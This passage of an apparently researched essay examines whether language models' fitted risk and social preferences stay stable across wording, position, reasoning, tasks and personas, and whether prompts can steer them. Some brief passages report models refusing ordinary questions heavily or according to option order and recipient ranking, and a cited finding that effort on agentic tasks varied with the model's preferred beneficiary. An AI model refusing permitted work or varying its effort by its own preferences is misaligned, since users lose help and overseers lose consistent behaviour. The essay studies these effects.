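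Researchers can fit richer formulas, such as prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains. Buchanan and Foster mention several but estimate only the quadratic formula. Richer formulas are also harder to identify from choices. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if a chooser's preferences vary at random but always follow expected utility, choice frequencies are enough to recover the distribution of those preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) examines whether this still holds for several alternatives to expected utility, including one with disappointment aversion.

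### When more risk aversion looks like less

Even with the right formula for utility, adding noise to it can make β impossible to recover. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function for money, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. People with ω above about 0.19 prefer the $5.

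With softmax noise, the probability of taking the gamble falls only until ω reaches about 0.75, where it is 22%, although it should keep falling as ω rises. It is back up to 33% at an ω of 2 and reaches 44% at 5. This happens because this utility function produces smaller numbers as ω rises, so the difference in utility between the gamble and the $5 shrinks towards zero and noise of a fixed size outweighs it.

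An analyst who sees someone take the gamble 33% of the time therefore can't tell whether ω is 2 or about 0.32, because both values give that probability. But the two values lead to different forecasts if the certain payment is $2 instead of $5. A person with an ω of 0.32 would then gamble 79% of the time, and a person with an ω of 2 would gamble 40% of the time.

The bias also appears in real data. In an experiment with 253 people, the standard method gave an average risk aversion of 0.66, while the method that Apesteguia and Ballester prefer gave 0.75. The gap was larger for the most risk-averse participants, at 1.46 versus 1.87, so forecasts based on the standard method would understate their risk aversion the most.

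Their preferred method, the random parameter model, puts the noise in ω instead of in the utilities. On each occasion the chooser draws a slightly different ω and follows it without error, so a higher average ω always means fewer risky choices. This method suits language models poorly because it implies that a chooser never takes an option that is worse at every value of ω, whereas softmax gives every token some probability. The researcher also knows that a language model's sampling noise enters through the logits.

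*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) argues that the criticism is valid but goes too far. An extremely risk-averse person looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, so two gambles with the same worst outcome will seem nearly equal. A weak preference is then correct, and the problem is the choice of gambles. In the paper's re-analysis of data from the same experiment, assuming equal noise for everyone confined the estimates to a narrow range. Letting the noise differ between people brought most of the estimates into line with those from other methods.

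That helps in practice but doesn't remove the problem. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that with this type of utility function, some pairs of gambles lead a more risk-averse person to choose the risky option more often, no matter how the noise differs between people. It recommends utility functions that don't produce such reversals.

Buchanan and Foster designed their formula with this problem in mind. The difference in score, Δμ − βΔR, is linear in β. On the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, every increase of 0.001 in β adds about one point to the safer portfolio's lead, so the lead never shrinks as β rises. An experiment with 106 people lends this some support. Bruner (2025), in *Does decision error decrease with risk aversion?*, found that among risk-averse participants, those who were more risk averse less often picked the riskier of two gambles with the same average payout.

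The straight line guarantees that a higher β means more safe choices only if κ stays the same. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (8B) have very different κ, so the more risk-averse of the two can take the riskier portfolio more often, even if both of its parameters are estimated correctly.

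## Whether the estimates survive changes of wording, order and context

The estimates for the twelve models all come from one wording of the portfolio question. Using them elsewhere relies on premise 3 of the argument for control, that β stays the same when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or changes the subject matter. Buchanan and Foster tested part of this premise by rewording the questions and by applying consistency checks that economists use on human choices. Two other studies from 2026 also changed the subject matter.

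### Consistency checks

One portfolio dominates another if it offers a higher expected return at less risk. Every positive β favors the dominant portfolio, so a model fails this check if it gives the dominated portfolio the higher probability. None of the twelve models failed.

Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers portfolio X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. If it preferred Z to X, a trader could charge it a small fee to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, then X for Z, and repeat the cycle until its money ran out. The share of sequences that passed the transitivity test ranged from 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.00 for four other models. Haiku's score may be slightly too low because Buchanan and Foster had to infer its preferences from 25 sampled answers per menu, and a few unrepresentative answers can reverse a close comparison.

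The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio. The score is 1 if a model splits its probability evenly between A and B, as a consistent chooser would, and 0 if it always picks the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 (8B) did best with 0.84, equivalent to a 58–42 split.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when the menu gains a third portfolio that is worse than both. If the addition changes the log odds by d, the score is 2/(1 + e^|d|), so a score of 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B). A score of 0.12 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log odds, enough to turn an even split into 94–6.

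This scoring makes models with a low κ look steadier than they are. Dividing the change in log odds by κ converts it into points of utility, about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B). By that measure the extra portfolio affects Llama more, although Llama's choices depend little on anything on the menu.

The perfect dominance scores are also weaker evidence of a stable β than they seem. A model would pass with a β of either 0.0001 or 0.01, so it could pass every time while its β moved between those values.

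### When position decides

On the menu with returns of 8% and 10%, Qwen 3 (14B) favors whichever portfolio comes first. Buchanan and Foster counted how often position decided the choice across many menus in seven open-weight models. It decided none of the choices in which one portfolio dominated the other, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those in which the two were nearly tied. For choices between return and risk, the rate ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 (8B).

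When two portfolios are nearly tied, the model scores them as worth almost the same, so letting position decide between them loses little value by that scoring. Position can still matter if a seller controls the order, because a broker that always listed its own fund first would win more of the close comparisons than it should.

The position effect also varies between sets of menus. Qwen 3 (8B) favored the first portfolio by an average of 0.3 logits on the menus designed for estimation, but favored the second by about 1.0 logits on randomly drawn menus. Using the effect measured on the first set to correct predictions on the second would usually shift them in the wrong direction.

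### The same menus in other words

Buchanan and Foster also put their menus to the seven open-weight models in two other wordings, with the same numbers. The compact version cuts most of the sentences and lists each portfolio in the form "expected return = 8%; standard deviation = 15%". The neutral version keeps full sentences but asks the model to "select" a portfolio rather than to choose an option. The last column of the table applies each pair of estimates to the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, leaving out position effects. It lists the three wordings in the same order as the other columns.

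| Model | β, main wording | β, compact | β, neutral | Picks the safer portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 72%, 57%, 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 57%, 49%, 53% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 82%, 75%, 75% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 62%, 62%, 56% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 98%, 95%, 99% |
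| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 71%, 74%, 53% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 59%, 62%, 58% |

Llama 3.1 (8B) goes from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to the least. Its β crosses about 0.0019, the value at which a chooser is indifferent on this menu, so its predicted favorite switches from the safer portfolio to the riskier one. Because its κ is so low, the predicted share of safe choices falls only from 57% to 49%. At a temperature near zero, though, the same change would take Llama from always picking the safer portfolio to never picking it.

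Llama almost stopped responding to the standard deviation in the compact wording. Its slope for risk fell by about 99%, while its slope for return only halved. The change in β therefore does not seem to be just an artifact of dividing by the slope for return, which is tiny. The formula fit Llama's logits equally well in both wordings, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the change.

Ministral's β is the same in the two alternative wordings but different in the main wording. Its main-wording estimate, 0.0114, is the highest of the twelve models, whose estimates span a nearly fourfold range. In the compact wording, Gemma 2 has the highest β of the seven models compared across wordings, at 0.0065. Gemma 4's estimates vary least between wordings, differing by about 13%.

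Estimates can also change with the language of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two OpenAI models answer lottery questions as simulated survey respondents, and the estimated risk attitudes differed significantly between English and Chinese. Because the models were imitating people, the difference may reflect what they had learned about speakers of each language.

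### Reasoning before the answer

A model's preferences might be steadier if it reasons before answering. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position effects in the table are in logits, and a positive number means a bias toward the portfolio that comes first.

| Model | β, direct answer | β, after reasoning | Position effect, direct answer | Position effect, after reasoning |
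| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

β fell by more than 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The position effect grew in all four. Part of that growth is a matter of scale, because reasoning also raised κ, in Llama's case from 0.039 to 0.182. Even after dividing by κ, the effect is larger in every model, and Llama's goes from about 4.5 points of utility to 14.

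In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models many versions of three pairs of gambles, changing the order, the kind of explanation requested, and whether the same amounts were presented as gains or losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely reacted to these changes, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 reacted strongly. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

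The reasoning models also came close to maximizing expected payoff, which amounts to a β of about zero. So they may be steady because they do a calculation whose answer doesn't depend on the wording.

### A stable preference or a stable procedure?

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in newer models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They measure a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as a gamble. They chose not to fit a utility function because they think the evidence doesn't support a single stable one for language models.

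In the basic task, the model chooses between a sure number of points in a game, from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of 20 points. A risk-averse model accepts a sure amount below the gamble's average of 10. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 but accepts 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral here.

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if this number stays the same when they repeat the question or change details that shouldn't matter. They varied the answer format and the order of the options, and showed the sure amounts together or one at a time. They also reworded the prompt in dozens of ways, including as a game show and in mock-archaic English, and added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." They call a model consistent if the number stays steady under larger changes, such as higher stakes, a different beneficiary or a realistic story.

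Rewording hardly changed the certainty equivalents of three of the four current models tested on all the rewordings. The study leaves out the most divergent fifth of the rewordings. Across the rest, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't change, Gemini 3.8 Flash's changed by 0.004 points, and Claude Opus 5's changed by 0.86 points. Opus 5's also changed by 1.46 points when the sure amounts were presented one at a time instead of together. The study describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but it was the least stable according to the study's own figures.

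Newer models are both more stable and closer to risk neutrality. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. In support of this, older models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for instance by letting them write out their reasoning.

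Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change, because most of the older models also calculated the expected value correctly but then chose based on the story in the prompt instead. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect what drove the choice.

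A model that follows a stable procedure for numerical gambles is as predictable on them as one with a stable preference, unless something in the situation makes it use another procedure. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to accepting about 8% less than the expected value, even though the prompt stated that value. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%.

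Some models' attitudes to risk also depended on who would benefit and what the choice was about. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 when it played for itself and 7.8 when it played for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk neutral in nearly all of the realistic stories but strongly risk averse when investing a teachers' pension fund. Buchanan and Foster's menus are also about investments, so a β estimated from them could greatly overstate how cautious models like these are in other matters.

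A model can also be stable without being risk neutral. Models were risk averse in stories where the low outcome had an explicit consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and rewording these stories moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the gap between the gamble's two outcomes. When the low outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips, the shift was 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt leaves it only one rule to follow, whatever that rule is. They looked at only three stories of each type, but the idea also explains why GPT-5.6 Sol could be completely stable in the game and still be cautious with a pension.

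A model can reasonably take more risks in one setting than in another, since most people would want a pension fund to take fewer risks than a player in a game. But a β estimated in one setting would give the wrong forecast in the other.

Claude Opus 5.5 is one exception to the trend towards stability. It refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a story about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

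### Drones, patients and investments

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, varied the subject matter of the decisions more widely. They had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone through wind, decide how urgently patients needed care, and invest a portfolio. Each participant rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. Comparing decisions made at the same perceived danger is meant to separate participants' risk preferences from their beliefs about the danger.

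For each task, the researchers measured how often a model made its most common decision at a given level of perceived danger. Averaged over the three tasks, the rate was 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96% for Qwen3-Max, 95% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 88% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 had the lowest average at 80%, falling to 66% on the task involving patients. The 96% rate overstates how steady Qwen3-Max was, because its danger ratings for identical drone flights varied widely.

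Sun and colleagues then ranked the six models from cautious to bold in each task. Five of them came in the same order all three times. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Leaving out the one model that doesn't fit makes the rankings look more consistent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the rankings were random, the chance of any five of the six models coming in the same order in all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400.

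A stable ranking is less useful for forecasting than a stable β would be, because knowing that a model is the second boldest of five doesn't indicate how likely it is to send a patient home. The models also ranked differently across tasks on sensitivity, meaning how sharply their decisions changed as perceived danger rose. Sensitivity plays a role similar to κ, and a forecast needs both boldness and sensitivity. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, when they already knew how it had gone, which weakens those results.

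### Does the estimate describe the model or the prompt?

For Llama 3.1 (8B), the estimated β of 0.0091 seems to describe only how the model responds to one particular paragraph of text. Defenders of the method have two replies to this objection.

Buchanan and Foster argue that a model's ranking of portfolios stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences changes, and that the instability is visible only when the model is close to indifferent. This is true of the dominance menus, but the ranking can change when the choice is between more return and less risk, because that choice depends on β. When Llama's β drops from 0.0091 to 0.00015, its ranking reverses for every pair of portfolios whose point of indifference lies between those values.

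The reply might work better for the ranking of models, as in Sun and colleagues' results, but the rewording test gives it mixed support. The rankings of the seven open-weight models by β in the main and compact wordings have a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order. Without Llama 3.1 (8B), the correlation rises to 0.66. Some comparisons hold in all three wordings. For instance, Gemma 2 is more risk averse than Gemma 4, which is more risk averse than both Qwen models. A buyer could rely on that order for portfolio questions, but not on the exact values.

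Other evidence also suggests that models differ in ways that prompts don't erase. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and report that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk averse, and that this added caution persists despite prompts. According to *AI with attitude?*, a University of Florida news article from October 2026, the group behind the drone study also found significant differences before and after training on human feedback in a follow-up benchmark. A model can be generally cautious even if no single β captures that tendency.

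The other reply, which is correct, is that estimates for people also shift with the method. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue found enormous variation in estimates of human discount rates, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more risk averse when real money was at stake. But people may be steadier than some of the models. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, changing the order or the framing affected the choices of 360 people far less than those of the conversational models, though the researchers pooled the human answers, so opposite reactions from different people could have canceled out. In any case, unstable human estimates are a reason to distrust forecasts about people and don't make a model's β more reliable.

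A researcher can put the same menu to a model in a hundred wordings without it remembering the earlier ones, which isn't possible with a person. A forecaster could then use the whole range of β estimates. Across the three wordings tested, Gemma 4's estimates run from 0.0044 to 0.0050, and every value in that range implies a preference for the safer portfolio on the menu with the 8% and 10% returns. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s estimates run from 0.00015 to 0.0091, a range that includes the point of indifference, so a forecaster who doesn't know the wording can't predict which portfolio the model will favor.

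## Whether measured preferences predict choices in other tasks

Buchanan and Foster's formula fits the open-weight models' choices well, but a good fit can partly reflect chance patterns in the data. A held-out test on new menus would detect this, although the new menus would have the same wording, format and subject as the old ones. An estimate of β could therefore predict choices on new menus and still fail to predict them in a different task, such as managing a client's account, and steering requires predicting choices in different tasks.

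Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a failure of this kind. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won.

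A panel of other language models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes. Texts written for an outcome that the writing model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a plea to do well won 77% of their comparisons, so the panel could detect extra effort. When the sponsor would fund something generally harmful, the models' texts won only about 40% of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

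### Stated principles and actual decisions

An easier way to forecast a model's decisions would be to ask it which principles it follows. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han asked each model 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and then gave it concrete scenarios that varied one detail at a time. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the paraphrases but follows it in 50% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on so many of the general questions that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

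In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people. This counts as a deviation, although someone can consistently accept one death to save five and refuse to accept two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which isn't about the model's own preferences. The measured gap therefore probably overstates how often the models contradicted themselves.

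Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid some of this vagueness by asking for numbers. They gave four models descriptions of patients and let them diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked the models how likely the disease was and how bad a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral would be relative to each other. These answers imply a decision. For instance, a model that considers a missed diagnosis nine times as bad as a false alarm, and can't defer, should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 10%.

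The costs the models stated matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions. Costs fitted to the decisions matched between 61% and 82%, but they had an advantage because they were tested on the same decisions used to fit them. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs matched 61% of decisions, barely more than the 60% matched by the costs it stated for individual patients.

In a harder test of the fitted costs, Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of disease to the prompt. If the costs were structural, combining them with the true probabilities should have predicted how much the models' decisions would improve. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, compared with 0.56 for prompts that specified the costs. Re-estimating the costs from the new decisions raised the first correlation to 0.75, but the researchers were then partly fitting the choices they wanted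 to predict. Stating a probability apparently changed the models' costs as well as their beliefs, much as a new inflation policy shifts the constant in Lucas's fitted line.

### Favorite causes and what follows from them

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed companies. They measured each model's preferences over 72 possible donation recipients in two ways. The model picked the recipient with the more positive impact on the world in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, and it ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

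The researchers then posed as a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice correlated with their measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to split among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But asking who deserves a donation is very close to asking who does the most good, so these results show little more than that the models gave the same answer to a reworded question.

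Refusals are better evidence, because a model that declines to answer isn't being asked to rank anything. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

The link mostly disappeared when the models had a task to perform. In one test, the user needed the right answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage of text in order to win $1,000 for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to do slightly worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

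The models also worked on multi-step research tasks and hacking challenges, using web search and a command line. Their success did not detectably depend on whether the donation would go to one of their five favorite recipients or one of their five least favorite. The researchers warn that they had too few trials to detect a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in another agentic task, the models' persistence did depend on who would receive the donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, since a model can give up sooner on some tasks without failing many more of them.

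One explanation Slama and colleagues suggest is that training models to be helpful pushes them to do a task well whoever benefits. If so, preferences would have the most influence when the model has something to decide, such as which charity to recommend. A reading test has a correct answer, so the lack of an effect there is only weak evidence about whether a β measured on portfolios would predict insurance choices. A better test would measure the same tradeoff in a different task.

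### Fifteen elicitation tasks and three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts ran a test of this kind in October 2026, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma 4 (31B), Meta's Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen 3.8 (27B), two very different sets of decisions and described both with one utility function. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is

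U = m × [(1 − h) × own payoff + h × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The material weight m is how much money matters, and h is the partner's share of that weight. The weight q penalizes differences between the two payoffs, or rewards them if q is negative. The weight e is how much the environment matters. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1.

The first set had fifteen elicitation tasks with 220 menus in total. For example, the models divided tokens between themselves and a passive recipient, or chose between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental organization.

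In the second set, the models played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, whose rule the prompt disclosed. Both players got ten tokens per round and chose a number from 0 to 10:

- In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that returned less than it cost to the contributor but also paid the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, it was a contribution towards a threshold, and if the two players fell short, they risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept.
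- In the common-pool game, it was the effort put into harvesting a shared resource, which paid less per unit when both players harvested heavily and could collapse.

Players in these games can contribute out of self-interest. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk game is 10 tokens, the partner gives 4, and a shortfall carries a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish player who contributes 6 keeps 4 tokens for certain, while one who contributes nothing keeps 1 on average. If the chance of loss is 30% and only half the tokens are at stake, contributing nothing leaves 8.5 on average, so contributing 6 would suggest concern for the partner or the environment. The researchers varied these details across 500 scenarios per game to separate these motives.

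A low contribution could also come from poor planning, so Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences together with several features of the decision process. Their formula for the probability of an action is

P = (1 − l) × [(1 − w) × P_long + w × P_short] + l/11

P_long is a softmax over κ times the expected utility of each action, counting all remaining rounds but giving later ones less weight if that fits the data better. P_short counts only the current round, and w is the probability that the model chooses according to P_short. Both include a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. The lapse rate l is the probability that the model picks one of the eleven actions at random.

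When the prompt contained no persona, the elicitation tasks and the games gave very different estimates. In the elicitation tasks, all three models weighted their own payoff and the recipient's about equally, so h was about 0.5, but in every game h was close to zero. The environmental weight was also high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was near zero in both.

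This difference can reverse a player's choice. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.7. If we ignore the environment, a player with an h of 0.5 gains 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15 from each token contributed and should give all ten. A player with an h of zero loses 0.4 per token and should keep them all.

### Does planning explain the gap?

A defender of elicitation could reply that the menus measured the right preferences but the choices in the games did not reveal them. For example, a generous model might contribute little because it misjudges what will happen in later rounds.

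Abels and colleagues tested this using only final rounds, where planning ahead plays no part. The prompt gave the partner's rule, so the models didn't have to guess its move. The researchers used the parameters estimated from the elicitation tasks to predict the outcomes of these rounds. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they took high payoffs and left the partner with low ones, although their elicitation choices implied a fairly even split.

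So the need to plan can't be the whole explanation, and the two settings differ in other ways. For example, the partner in a game receives ten tokens every round, while the recipient in an elicitation task gets only what the model gives, and many people would be more generous to the recipient. The menu in an elicitation task also lists the payoffs, whereas a player in a game has to work them out from the rules. Abels and colleagues used a single description of each game, so the wording might explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who had only the elicitation results would have overestimated the models' generosity in the games.

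### Personas at the extremes and in the middle

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 personas, each describing in words what the model should care about, and compared the intended weights with the estimated ones. One persona has no preferences, so only the other 23 have intended weights. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. The averages below show where the intended and estimated weights agree.

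| Weight | Target | Games | Elicitation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's share (h) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (h) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (q) | −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material (m) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Material (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

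The personas match most of the extreme targets almost exactly, but they match the middle ones less closely. In the games, personas with a target material weight of 1/3 are nearly indistinguishable on average from those with a target of 1/2. This is compatible with the high correlations, because matching the extremes is enough to produce them.

An extreme persona is easier to follow because it settles almost every decision. A model told to care only about the environment should always take the greenest option. A model told to balance its own payoff against the environment also has to decide how many tokens a unit of environmental benefit is worth, which the persona doesn't specify. Some personas also favor one side. In one with equal targets for money and the environment, environmental consequences get "particularly strong consideration", so a model that favored the environment would be following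 its instructions.

The scale of the weights also makes errors at the extremes look small. Choices reveal only exchange rates, such as e/m, the number of tokens that one environmental unit is worth. If money and the environment are the only concerns, a rate of 1 gives an environmental weight of 0.5, a rate of 2 gives 0.67, and any rate of 19 or more gives a weight between 0.95 and 1. So a model that would give up 20 tokens for an environmental unit and one that would give up 1,000 both appear to match a target weight of 1.

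The confusion between 1/3 and 1/2 may have a simpler cause, which is that the model ignores one of its concerns. In this set of personas, a material weight of 1/2 means that the model has one other concern of equal importance, and 1/3 means that it has two. Ignoring one of those two would raise the material weight from 1/3 to 1/2. Abels and colleagues list several possible causes for the departures from the targets but don't test them. They also note that the averages mix different personas, so individual personas might still be distinguishable.

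Even an extreme persona didn't always have the same effect across games. The persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Someone who tested the prompt only in the collective-risk game would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

When the researchers fixed the preferences at their intended values and re-estimated only the decision process, the formula predicted held-out choices less well in every game, so the departures from those values aren't just estimation errors. A user who wants to predict a persona's choices is therefore better off estimating its weights from behavior than taking them from the prompt.

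### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues then used the parameters estimated in one game, without adjusting them, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly error-free planner that follows the persona's intended weights. The transferred parameters predicted the model's action more accurately than the planner did in most comparisons, including all of those for the collective-risk game. The exceptions were some predictions for Qwen in the common-pool game, and those for Muse in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool game.

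The transferred parameters did even better against the planner on measures that score the whole probability distribution, but the planner is a weak comparison on those measures. It assigns nearly all the probability to one action each time, so they penalize it heavily whenever the model does anything else.

Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games, possibly because its contributions cost the player immediately, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game. For all three models, parameters from the common-pool game predicted the overall payoffs and environmental effects in the public goods game less accurately than the planner did.

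The material and environmental weights in one game also tracked estimates from another game more closely than they tracked estimates from the elicitation tasks. For a bank, this suggests testing a model on simulated client accounts instead of relying on portfolio questions with one-letter answers. The simulation would have to resemble the real job, though, and these three games are much more like each other than like managing money.

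The transfer results are averages over the 23 personas with targets, so the prompt contained the same persona in both games. The parameters may have carried over because the model has stable preferences or because it followed the same instructions twice, and the difference matters for steering. In the estimates without a persona, the partner's share was close to zero in all three games, which offers some support for stable preferences. But the environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk game than in the common-pool game for every model, even though the models had no instruction to care more about the environment in one game than in the other.

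## Steering by instructions, framing and personas

A prompt can state the tradeoff a model should apply, reword the same problem, or ask the model to act as a particular character. Each of these can change an estimated preference parameter, but steering also requires predicting how much it will change. An instruction to treat a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm gives the target value directly. Predicting the effect of a persona, such as a secretary with a competitive streak, requires earlier trials of the same description because it doesn't include a target value.

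### Stating the tradeoff

Yamin and colleagues tested numerical instructions in their medical study, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. Their estimates combine each model's decisions with the disease probabilities it reported separately.

They fitted a cost F for a false alarm, M for a missed diagnosis and D for deferring. If p is the probability of disease the model reported, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F for diagnosing the disease, p × M for ruling it out, and D for deferring. A softmax turns these expected costs into choice probabilities. The choices determine only the ratios M/F and D/F, because doubling all three costs and the softmax's noise leaves every probability the same.

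Suppose the prompt sets F at 1, M at 4 and D at 0.5. A model that follows these values should rule out the disease when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Anyone who knows the model's beliefs can therefore forecast its decisions.

The fitted ratios don't depend much on random errors in the reported beliefs. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical ratio by 2.5% at most. A model that consistently misreported its beliefs would still distort the ratios.

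When asked to state their own costs, the models generally rated a missed diagnosis as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The fitted costs matched the decisions better, but partly because several models deferred almost every time in some conditions, which a cost function can easily match by giving deferral a cost of nearly zero.

When Yamin and colleagues put a cost function in the prompt and re-estimated the ratios, the ratios usually moved in the right direction. They count a ratio as on target if it moves 80% to 120% of the distance to the target on a log scale. For a model that starts with M/F at 1 and has a target of 4, that means finishing between about 3.0 and 5.3.

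GPT-5 with high reasoning effort hit the target more often than the other models, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was the most likely to fall short, and its ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot and DeepSeek R1 the most likely to move the wrong way, so no single correction would fix all four.

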